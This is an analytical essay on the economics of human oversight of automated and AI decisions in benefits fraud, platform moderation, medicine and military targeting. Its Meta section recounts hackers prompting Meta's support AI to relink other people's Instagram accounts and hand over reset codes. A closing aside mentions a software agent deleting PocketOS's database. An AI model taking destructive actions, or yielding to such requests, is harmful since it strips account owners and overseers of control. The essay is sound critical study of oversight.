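Michigan's unemployment agency launched MiDAS in October 2013. Until August 2015, the software could find someone guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case. It searched for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, and sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly across a quarter, including weeks in which the person had earned nothing. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

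The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period.

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The lower rate suggests that employees stopped some false accusations, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Employees still took part in almost 10,000 wrong findings, so their involvement was not enough to make the system safe.

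Michigan's unemployment agency reportedly cut about 400 jobs, a third of its staff, around the time it introduced the MiDAS software. Having a caseworker check each of the 40,195 automated fraud findings would have cost only about $1.4 million, assuming an hour per finding at $35 an hour. Michigan refunded about $21 million and agreed in 2022 to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. By then, the state had taken wages and tax refunds from some of the people it had accused, and some had gone bankrupt.

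Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and expanded the following year. Officials had previously investigated when a person's tax record didn't match the income they had reported while on benefits, and could ask employers for payslips. They handled about 20,000 such cases a year. The new system sent roughly that many letters a week and left recipients to prove they owed nothing.

The software divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate what they had earned each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and was unemployed for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The system could claim back benefits paid during the months without work, even if the person had reported their income correctly. An official with the payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

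Robodebt's error rate is less clear than Michigan's 85%. In early 2017 the government said that about one in five people who received a letter owed nothing. That probably understates the errors, because many people couldn't find old payslips and paid anyway. The legal failure was much wider. In 2019 the government conceded in court that it couldn't establish a debt from averaged income alone. It had used averaging to claim at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected A$751 million.

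The government repaid that money and cancelled the remaining debts. It also agreed in 2020 to pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. If an official had spent four hours checking each person's case, at A$50 an hour, the checks would have cost A$87 million, or about 15% of the compensation.

Keeping the human check would have cost each government less overall than removing it. But the savings from removing it appeared in the next budget, while the largest settlements came seven years after MiDAS stopped making findings alone and nine years after Robodebt expanded. The officials who removed the checks didn't have to fund the settlements, and people on benefits had little chance of forcing payment sooner.

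### Account recovery and risk reviews at Meta

Losses are divided similarly in customer service when the customers don't pay for the service. In March 2026, Meta introduced an AI support assistant that could help people locked out of their Instagram accounts (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*). Hackers discovered that if they asked it to link somebody else's account to a new email address, it would send that address what they needed to reset the password. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

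The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which lasted from 17 April until its discovery on 31 May. Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that its count was an upper bound because some of the resets may have been genuine. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher number.

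In its *Incident Notification* (2026), Meta says that the AI tool worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code that should have confirmed that the email address belonged to the account. A person approving each reset might have noticed the unfamiliar address, but customer support workers also fall for such tricks. If a support worker costs $20 an hour and needs six minutes per request, each check costs $2. If there were 50 genuine requests for each suspicious one, checking them all would have cost about $2 million. The fix Meta promised, a rule that rejects unknown addresses, costs almost nothing per request. With that rule in place, a person could have reviewed only the cases where someone had truly lost access to their old email.

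The assistant supplemented human support that was already thin. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog's complaint that recovering a locked account could take weeks. Poor support costs Meta little, because users don't pay for Instagram and can't easily move their followers to another service. People whose accounts are stolen can lose private messages and sometimes their livelihood.

Meta has also automated some of its internal risk reviews. Until 2025, employees who specialised in privacy and social harms reviewed nearly all new features before launch. According to NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, internal documents showed that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists the risks and what to do about them. A person reviews the project if it involves new risks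 or if the team asks for a human review. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in the department that had done the reviews.

Most of the cost of these reviews probably came from delay. If a feature would earn $1 million a week, delaying it for two weeks costs $2 million, compared with perhaps $10,000 for the reviewers' time. The Information reported that executives thought the reviews had slowed launches, and that product teams would make the final decision on which privacy risks were acceptable.

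Meta says it automates only low-risk decisions, keeps human experts for "novel and complex issues" and audits the automated decisions. This would be sensible if the risky projects reached the experts. But NPR's documents showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas such as risks to young people and AI safety. Product teams also have a large say in what to escalate, and Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at the company, told NPR that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

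EU users may keep more protection because, according to the documents, Meta's Irish headquarters will continue to oversee decisions for the EU. That fits the view that firms keep human checks where a regulator can penalize them. But Meta has also been under an American privacy settlement since 2012, and the prospect of a penalty didn't stop it from automating the reviews. Meta hasn't published the results of its audits, which would show how many serious risks the new system misses.

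### The four figures for back-office work

Health insurance provides most of the evidence for this setting, and the catch rate is again the figure that companies don't publish.

| Measure | Estimate for back-office decisions |
|---|---|
| Marginal cost of a check | At $150 an hour, $0.05 for a 1.2-second signature and $25 for a ten-minute review; a few hundred dollars for a full manual denial, according to former Cigna executives |
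| Coverage | In principle, every medical refusal where the law requires a clinician; about 8% of Upstart's completed loans; none of the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone |
| Catch rate | Unpublished; close to zero when the reviewer doesn't open the file |
| Who bears the loss | The firm when it pays too much; the claimant when it wrongly refuses, unless an appeal, a court or a regulator shifts the loss back |

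An insurer could estimate how often its refusals are wrong by having independent doctors re-examine a random 1,000 of them for ten minutes each. The audit would cost only about $25,000 and would estimate the error rate to within about three percentage points. Unlike the reversal rates that insurers now report, it would include patients who never appealed.

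## Content moderation

Unlike a health insurer, which could afford to have a doctor read every request it refuses, a social media company can't afford to have anyone look at most of what its users post, because there is so much of it and each post earns so little. Software therefore does most of the moderation on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also began giving language models much of the moderation work it had left to people.

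### From upload to appeal

When someone posts on Facebook, software examines the post first. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of tool. Rate limits stop accounts that post as fast as a bot. Matching tools look for copies of images, links and text that Meta already knows break its rules. AI classifiers estimate how likely new material is to break a rule. The software can then leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a moderator.

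Users can also report a post. Software sorts the moderators' queue by how serious the possible violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Together these roughly indicate the expected harm, so this is a sensible use of moderators' limited time. But some reports never reach a moderator. Meta declined to say how many, according to Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023).

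People can appeal when a platform removes their post or rejects their report. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) doesn't allow platforms to leave these appeals entirely to software. The median appeal on Facebook and Instagram takes 0.9 hours. People who lose can go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies sent Meta 491 decisions about Facebook and reversed Meta's position in 295 of them. Their decisions aren't binding, and Meta carried out 32% of them.

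### What it costs to look at a post

Published figures for the cost of a moderation decision are scarce and old. In 2019, The Verge described a moderator at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix, where pay was $15 an hour. He judged up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. At that wage, 30 seconds cost about 13 cents, while a full day's wages spread over 400 posts came to 30 cents per decision, before the cost of managers, training and counselling.

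Users produced hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Checking 200 billion items at 30 cents each would cost $60 billion, more than Meta's $51 billion in revenue that quarter.

Checking only the removals would be much cheaper. Software removed 19.3 million posts (not counting advertisements and marketplace listings) from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025. Having a person look at each one would have cost about $5.8 million.

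Meta has little financial reason to have reviewers check removals of ordinary posts. Its revenue averaged at most 26 cents per item, so suppose it loses 26 cents when it wrongly removes an ordinary post. If a reviewer catches 80% of wrongful removals, a 30-cent check would lose money even if every removal were wrong. A check pays for itself only when a mistake could cost Meta much more, for example by driving away advertisers or bringing a fine.

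A language model is far cheaper than a person. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens (fragments of words), a model that reads 3,000 tokens of rules and text costs 0.3 cents per decision, a hundredth of the moderator's wages for each decision. Running it on 200 billion items would still cost $600 million a quarter, so it makes sense for simpler tools to screen them first.

Even a low error rate produces many mistakes at this volume. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted over 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day. Meta presents this as less than 0.1% of all content, but nearly all of that content was never at risk of removal. Since Meta removed less than 1% of content, its figures are consistent with one removal in ten being wrong.

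### Which decisions people still make

The DSA requires the largest platforms to publish the error rates of their automated tools and the languages their moderators speak, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU from January to June 2025 also group removals by the rule each post broke.

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Restored posts as a share of appeals |
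|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 378,000 | 77% | 46% |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,000 | 68% | 27% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,000 | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 683,000 | 11% | 16% |
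| All reasons, including others | 23.8 million | 81% | 35% |

People made 89% of the removals for violence and incitement and less than 1% of those for spam. This is evidence against the claim that the most dangerous work within a single company gets the least human attention. The software's limits probably explain part of the pattern, since it can recognize a spam message sent thousands of times more easily than a threat that depends on context. The figures also leave out content that stayed up, such as a call to violence that no moderator saw because a classifier missed it and nobody reported it.

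Software seems to make more mistakes than people in some of these categories. Meta removed posts for nudity and child exploitation mostly automatically, and it restored the equivalent of 7.6% and 6.8% of them, respectively. For incitement, where people made most of the decisions, the figure was 2.8%. The comparison is rough because the categories differ in difficulty and some of the restored posts were removed in an earlier period.

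Meta also has people review every formal notice that a post is illegal, except duplicates. It received about 654,000 of these notices in the half-year and removed or restricted content in response to roughly a fifth of them. Under the DSA, a notice can make a platform liable for illegal content it leaves up, so Meta checks most thoroughly where a mistake could cost it money.

Banned users have less protection. Software made 97% of the 108.7 million account terminations on Facebook in the same period. Most of the accounts were probably fake, but Meta received 3.8 million appeals and restored 862,000 accounts. As with stolen Instagram accounts, the user bears most of the loss, since Meta has 264 million users in the EU.

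Meta (2026) says people will keep a key role in appeals against account bans. But the European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's systems for reporting illegal content and challenging decisions don't meet the requirements of the Digital Services Act (DSA), according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

In child safety, a missed message may leave a child with an abuser, and a false alarm may lead the police to investigate an innocent parent. Meta's platforms sent 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US clearing house for such reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Paying reviewers $20 an hour to spend ten minutes on each report would cost $8.7 million, which Meta could easily afford.

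Human review can also speed up an investigation. In 2021, a US appeals court ruled that police had needed a warrant to open files that software had reported and no employee had viewed, so police can take longer to act on an unchecked report. Meta says people will keep a key role in reports to law enforcement, but it hasn't published how many of its child safety reports a person reads before Meta sends them.

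### Languages with few moderators

Checking a post costs more in a language with few users because moderators are paid even when they have nothing to review, just as spare remote staff made each Waymo stop expensive. Keeping one moderator on duty around the clock at $20 an hour costs $3,360 a week. If 2,000 posts need review that week and each takes 30 seconds, the moderators spend only about 17 hours making decisions, and each decision costs $1.68. In a language with enough posts to keep moderators busy, the same decision costs 17 cents.

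Meta publishes how many reviewers it has for each official EU language. Dividing the number of Facebook users in the countries concerned by the number of reviewers gives a rough measure of coverage. The last column shows how often Meta restored posts after software had acted on them.

| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users per reviewer | Automated actions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 41,000 | 6.8% |
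| German (Germany and Austria) | 635 | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Polish | 135 | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 191,000 | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 3 | 367,000 | 10.2% |

Each Latvian-language reviewer covers about six times as many users as each German-language reviewer. Many people in Latvia speak Russian, but even if only 60% of Latvia's users post in Latvian, each reviewer still covers 220,000 users. Three people each working 40 hours a week can't cover all 168 hours in the week. The reviewers also handle Instagram, whose users aren't in these figures. A separate pool of about 4,600 people worldwide reviews material, such as nudity, that doesn't depend on language.

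Latvian fits the prediction that oversight is thinnest where a check costs most per post. The other languages fit it less well. Poland has over ten times as many Facebook users as Croatia, which should make Polish moderators cheaper per post, yet Poland has more than four times as many users per reviewer. This may be because Meta finds more rule-breaking in some countries or has contractors in convenient places.

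The overturn rates don't show that small languages suffer more mistakes, as Latvian has a lower rate than German. But Meta can only overturn a mistake that somebody notices, so three busy reviewers could produce a low rate by missing most of the errors. Comparing platforms doesn't help much either, because the EU's public database of moderation decisions doesn't record the language of the post. *Trading nuance for scale?* analysed 439 million decisions in that database by eight large platforms and found that software had made the vast majority.

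Having too few moderators who speak a language is most dangerous during a conflict. In early 2015, when people in Myanmar were using Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya minority, the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts, according to a later Reuters report. In 2018, Facebook accepted that it hadn't done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Almost all of the harm fell on people who could neither sue the company nor escape it by leaving the platform.

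Language models could help most in places like this, because running one costs about the same in Burmese as in English. Meta says its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions, expects them to improve moderation in languages with little training data, according to *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. The board warns that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. Checking how well a model handles Latvian slang requires Latvian speakers, so Meta will have the most trouble measuring errors in languages where it has the fewest reviewers.

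### Meta's change to language models

In May 2025, Meta said that language models had begun to outperform people in selected policy areas (WYSU, 2025). In March 2026, it announced that over several years it would introduce more advanced AI wherever it consistently outperformed existing methods. Meta would also rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

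Meta reported that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It said they also found 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any team had caught.

In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of Meta's requests for human review. Meta planned to cut human review by more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates that replacement to 2025, while 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, dates it to 2026. The later date is more plausible because Meta wrote in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy these systems.

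The Financial Times' sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost is the reason. That figure looks high for moderation alone. About 40,000 people work on safety and security for Meta, and at an average of $50,000 each they would cost $2 billion a year. The reported saving may be based on a much higher cost per person, or include staff that Meta would otherwise have had to hire.

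Meta instead cites quality, saying that, on average, its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and find 10% more violations. Staff who spoke to the Financial Times said the models still removed or hid harmless posts. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that critics inside the company called its performance measures inadequate, which Meta denies.

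In November, other employees told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users now found it harder to get mistakes corrected. They also described "skeleton teams". According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff left, whereas bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes cuts of half or two-thirds. Meta's EU figures show a smaller overall fall, from about 7,700 moderators in March to about 5,900 in its August report, according to the trade publication Social Media Today.

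Meta and its employees could both be right. Suppose that people make 1,000 mistakes, 825 in major languages and 175 in all the others. If models make 20% fewer mistakes in the major languages (660) and 20% more in the others (210), the total falls by 13% to 870, but speakers of the smaller languages are worse off. An average over all posts can also hide lower accuracy in rare but serious categories such as incitement.

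A single mistake by a model can also affect more posts than one by a human moderator. A model that misreads a slang word, for example, may remove every post that uses it. In late 2025, a software bug briefly more than doubled Meta's mistaken removals.

Outside evidence is weak so far. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times the earlier monthly rate, but more people may have heard of the group and reported their cases. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

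A blind test could settle much of the dispute. For each EU language, independent speakers could judge 1,000 removed posts and 1,000 that moderators or models had reviewed and left up, without knowing who or what made each decision. If three people spent two minutes on each post at $30 an hour, testing all 24 languages would cost about $144,000. The results would need to show each language and type of violation separately, and compare models with people on the same posts. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to collect more data on the new systems and publish its assessments.

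### TikTok's cuts

TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2024, but none dedicated to Maltese (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the first half of 2026, the number of moderators had fallen 41% to 3,738, while TikTok's EU audience had reached 189 million, according to Social Media Today. That is about 51,000 users per moderator across all languages.

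Software made 94.1% of TikTok's 104 million EU removals in the first half of 2026 without human review. For the previous half-year, TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions had proved correct, as Social Media Today also reports. If that rate held, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in early 2026 were wrong. Having a person check all 98 million at 30 cents each would have cost $29 million. If reviewers had caught 80% of the mistakes, each one caught would have cost about $16. Most people wouldn't pay that much to restore a video, but some people who sell through TikTok lose far more than that when a video is removed.

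Much of the reduction came through office closures and layoffs. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok cut 300 moderation jobs in London, 300 in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in 2025. In July 2026, TikTok announced plans to cut another 667 jobs in Ireland, or 40% of its staff there, mostly in the moderation and safety department. The Irish cuts came too late to affect the figure of 3,738.

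TikTok said the London cuts were part of a reorganisation that would concentrate safety work in fewer places and make more use of new technology. It also said that software already does most of the work. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports that automated tools made over 97% of TikTok's 188 million video removals worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Israel adds that platforms are moving some of the work to countries where labour is cheaper, which suggests that software cannot do all of it.

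The Irish cuts may affect moderation of the most dangerous material. In an open letter, the workers' union listed specialists in child abuse images, violent extremism and self-harm among those at risk of losing their jobs. The union has an interest in stressing these jobs, and the letter doesn't establish how many such specialists would remain. TikTok did not answer Israel's questions. In the same month, the European Commission accused TikTok of failing to protect children adequately, which could lead to a large fine.

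### The harm to moderators

Automation also spares people from looking at terrible things. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that the material included child sexual exploitation, rape, terrorism and animal abuse. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former American moderators, some of whom had developed post-traumatic stress disorder. That averages about $4,600 each, which doesn't undo the injury. For a moderator who judged 100,000 posts in a year, the payment adds roughly 5 cents to the cost of each decision.

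A platform usually doesn't pay for all of this harm to moderators, particularly when contractors employ them in countries with weaker protection. A human check therefore costs more than the platform records in its accounts, and society may be better off with fewer checks than the platform would choose.

The argument that automation protects moderators from trauma is strongest for material that software can recognise reliably. If a matching tool finds a known image of child abuse, nobody needs to see it again. Meta plans to give AI more of the repetitive reviews of graphic content, and TikTok said in 2025 that its technology had cut the number of graphic videos its moderators viewed by 60%. The argument doesn't apply to checking whether a joke is hateful or an account ban is fair, since that work rarely traumatises anyone. As moderator numbers fall, those who remain may see a higher proportion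 of disturbing cases and could need shorter shifts.

### The four figures for content moderation

Platforms publish more about moderation than insurers or robotaxi companies do about their own checks, largely because EU law requires it. They still don't publish the share of violations that moderators catch.

| Measure | Estimate for content moderation |
|---|---|
| Marginal cost of a check | About $0.13 to $0.30 in wages at $15 an hour; over $1 in a language with too little work to fill a shift |
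| Coverage | People made 19% of Facebook's EU removals in early 2025 and 6% of TikTok's in early 2026; unpublished for posts that stay up |
| Catch rate | Unpublished; Meta says its models find 10% more violations than people, but not what share either finds |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly users and the people that harmful posts target; the platform through lost advertising and fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the DSA |

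## Two comparison cases: medicine and military targeting

Mistakes in medicine and military targeting can kill people, and checking for them requires expensive experts. But the people harmed by a skipped check have much more legal recourse in medicine. An American patient can sue over a bad prescription, and a doctor who approved it can lose their licence. The family of someone killed abroad by a misdirected American missile usually has no claim, because US law generally bars lawsuits over the military's combat operations. If oversight depends more on who bears the loss than on how severe the harm is, we should expect people to supervise AI more closely in medicine than in war.

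### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

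The service starts at $4.99 a month. If a doctor who costs $150 an hour spent two minutes checking each prescription, each check would cost $5, about the whole first month's fee at that price. A company charging that little has a strong reason to stop checking every case.

If the physicians find no errors among 500 patients, Utah can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%, or 0.75% if physicians catch only 80% of errors. The reviews can't rule out rarer mistakes. One that affects 1 patient in 5,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing among the 500.

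Whether that is good enough depends on the harm an error would cause. Suppose a wrong cream costs $200 in irritation and an extra appointment. A $5 check that catches 80% of errors then pays for itself only if more than 3.1% of prescriptions are wrong, so 500 clean cases would be ample evidence for checking less. If instead the AI mistakes a dangerous condition for acne, at a cost of $100,000, the same check pays for itself at an error rate of 1 in 16,000. At that rate, there is a 97% chance that 500 patients would include no such error. The short list of treatments limits the harm from the medicine, but not from a missed diagnosis.

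Nolla can also be held liable for its mistakes. Its 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars it from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law the agreement doesn't waive. Few people will hire a lawyer over a rash, so the threat of lawsuits should deter serious errors more than minor ones.

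In an earlier Utah pilot with higher-stakes medicines, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and that reviewers then check a random sample of about 10%. Patients pay $4 per renewal. At $150 an hour, a one-minute check of every renewal would cost $2.50 each, while checking one in ten would cost an average of 25 cents per renewal.

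Doctronic says its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). This figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the physician could be wrong when the two disagree, and both could be wrong when they agree. If the disagreements were spread evenly, 250 renewals would include only two or three, too few to show which patients the system handles badly.

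In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the pilot. They strongly recommended suspending it, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Less than six months later, it also approved Nolla's pilot.

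Full review of AI prescription renewals can end after 250 cases in a drug class, even though mistakes with diabetes medicine can do more damage than mistakes with acne cream. This is slight evidence against the idea that medicine always checks riskier work more. But the AI has less to decide in a renewal, because a licensed professional has already chosen the medicine.

### Mammography in Sweden

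Measuring how often a rare, serious error happens takes far more than 500 people. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, software first scored the mammograms for risk. Two radiologists read those with the highest score, and one radiologist read the rest with help from the software.

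A radiologist still read every mammogram, but most no longer got a second reading. If the software sends one woman in ten to two radiologists and the rest to one, 100 women require 110 readings instead of 200, a 45% cut. Interim results showed a 44% reduction.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76.

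The 12% fall was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer of these cancers to 18% more. But the trial's main purpose was to show that AI-supported reading wasn't much worse than reading by two radiologists, and it did. In a group of only 500 women, researchers would have expected fewer than one such cancer.

The benefit to patients is also smaller than the improvement in detection suggests. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women (6.4 rather than 5.0), but cancers diagnosed between screenings fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening without harm from the delay, or would never have caused symptoms. Even so, the trial found no sign that removing most of the second readings made screening worse.

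Sweden's public health service pays for reading mammograms and for treating most of the cancers that radiologists miss. So it has a financial reason to find out whether cheaper reading leads to more missed cancers, although the woman whose cancer is missed is still harmed the most.

### Maven and the opening of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began a large-scale attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, described the attack as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003.

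Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer has said that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a method of attack and the weapons to use. An officer who approves a strike may therefore be judging a case that the software has assembled, which can look consistent even if the underlying records are wrong.

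On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, though other counts range from about 150 to 180. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, next to a naval base that seems to have been the intended target.

### Who or what was at fault in Minab

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 26 November. The head of Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July. In October, officials intended to withhold them until after the November midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past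 Midterms* (2026).

Most public information comes from unnamed officials. One told NPR in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). President Trump said in June that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report, adding "I don't think it was us" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation from September, based on officials involved in the internal review. Erfan (2026) summarises it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, in a newsletter openly hostile to the administration. American databases still listed the site as military, although walls had separated the school from the base by 2017 and a 2018 satellite image showed a playground. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

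According to the same account, Maven helped staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some of them expected it to flag outdated intelligence, but it didn't. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm prevention team from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

Other reports put less blame on the software. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that officials told the New York Times AI was unlikely to be the cause. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people. It adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photos with older ones, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

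Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software caused the strike. After Minab, it added a feature to Maven that re-examines intelligence and flags inconsistencies that people missed. The addition suggests that software could have helped with this check, though it doesn't prove that the earlier version was at fault.

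These accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People probably supplied the wrong information, and the software probably helped them act on it faster than they could question it. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement.

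### Review time per target

Neither the Pentagon nor the press has published a measured review time per target for the Iran campaign. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long each review took, because many teams work at once and planners can choose fixed targets long before a war. If 50 reviewers each worked 12 hours, they could spend an average of 36 minutes on each target. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor only that the time available for review is very short.

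In *'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel had used an AI system of that name in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him that early in the war they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army had checked a random sample and found that the system was wrong about 10% of the time. Checking the target's sex would catch almost none of the cases where the system mistook a male civilian for a militant.

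The Israeli military disputed this account. It said its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target was lawful. The head of US Central Command has said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to The Slop. Both statements concern whether a human reviews each target, and a military could satisfy them with a 20-second review or a two-hour one. Neither military has published how many wrong targets its reviewers catch.

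### What a careful check would have cost

The wages for a careful review are small by military standards. If an analyst who earns $60 an hour spent two hours comparing old and new images of each site, the check would cost $120, or $120,000 for 1,000 targets. A single Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million. Even if only one target in 10,000 were wrong and analysts caught 80% of those errors, preventing each mistaken strike would cost an average of $1.5 million in wages.

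Delay is a more serious objection. Those reviews would take 2,000 hours, so finishing them in a day would require 250 people working eight hours each. A mobile missile launcher may be gone in minutes, and waiting could get the military's own troops killed. But the school had been visibly separate from the base for about nine years. Ten analysts could have checked 1,000 fixed sites in five working weeks, well before anyone ordered an attack.

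Time pressure can therefore explain why the review was rushed that day, but not why nobody had corrected the record earlier. As with the software agent that deleted PocketOS's database, the check took little effort, but someone had to arrange it in advance.

### Does the loss explain the difference?

The table uses the illustrative wages above, and assumes that a radiologist costs $150 an hour and reads a mammogram in a minute.

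| Measure | Acne prescriptions in Utah | Mammography in Sweden | American targeting in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal cost of a check | About $5 | About $2.50 | About $120, plus any delay |
| Coverage | All of the first 500 patients' decisions, then a weekly sample | Every mammogram, by one or two radiologists | Every strike, according to Central Command |
| Catch rate | Unpublished | 80.5% of cancers, for radiologists and AI together | Unpublished |
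| Who bears the loss | The patient, and Nolla if the patient sues | The patient and the public health service | The victims and their families |

The available evidence suggests that people check AI less carefully in air strikes than in medicine, despite the higher stakes. That evidence is limited to one disastrous case and the accounts of anonymous officials. Medicine also reduced its checks openly, through a limited pilot in Utah and a randomised trial in Sweden. This pattern fits the view that institutions supervise AI more carefully when the people it harms can impose costs on them.

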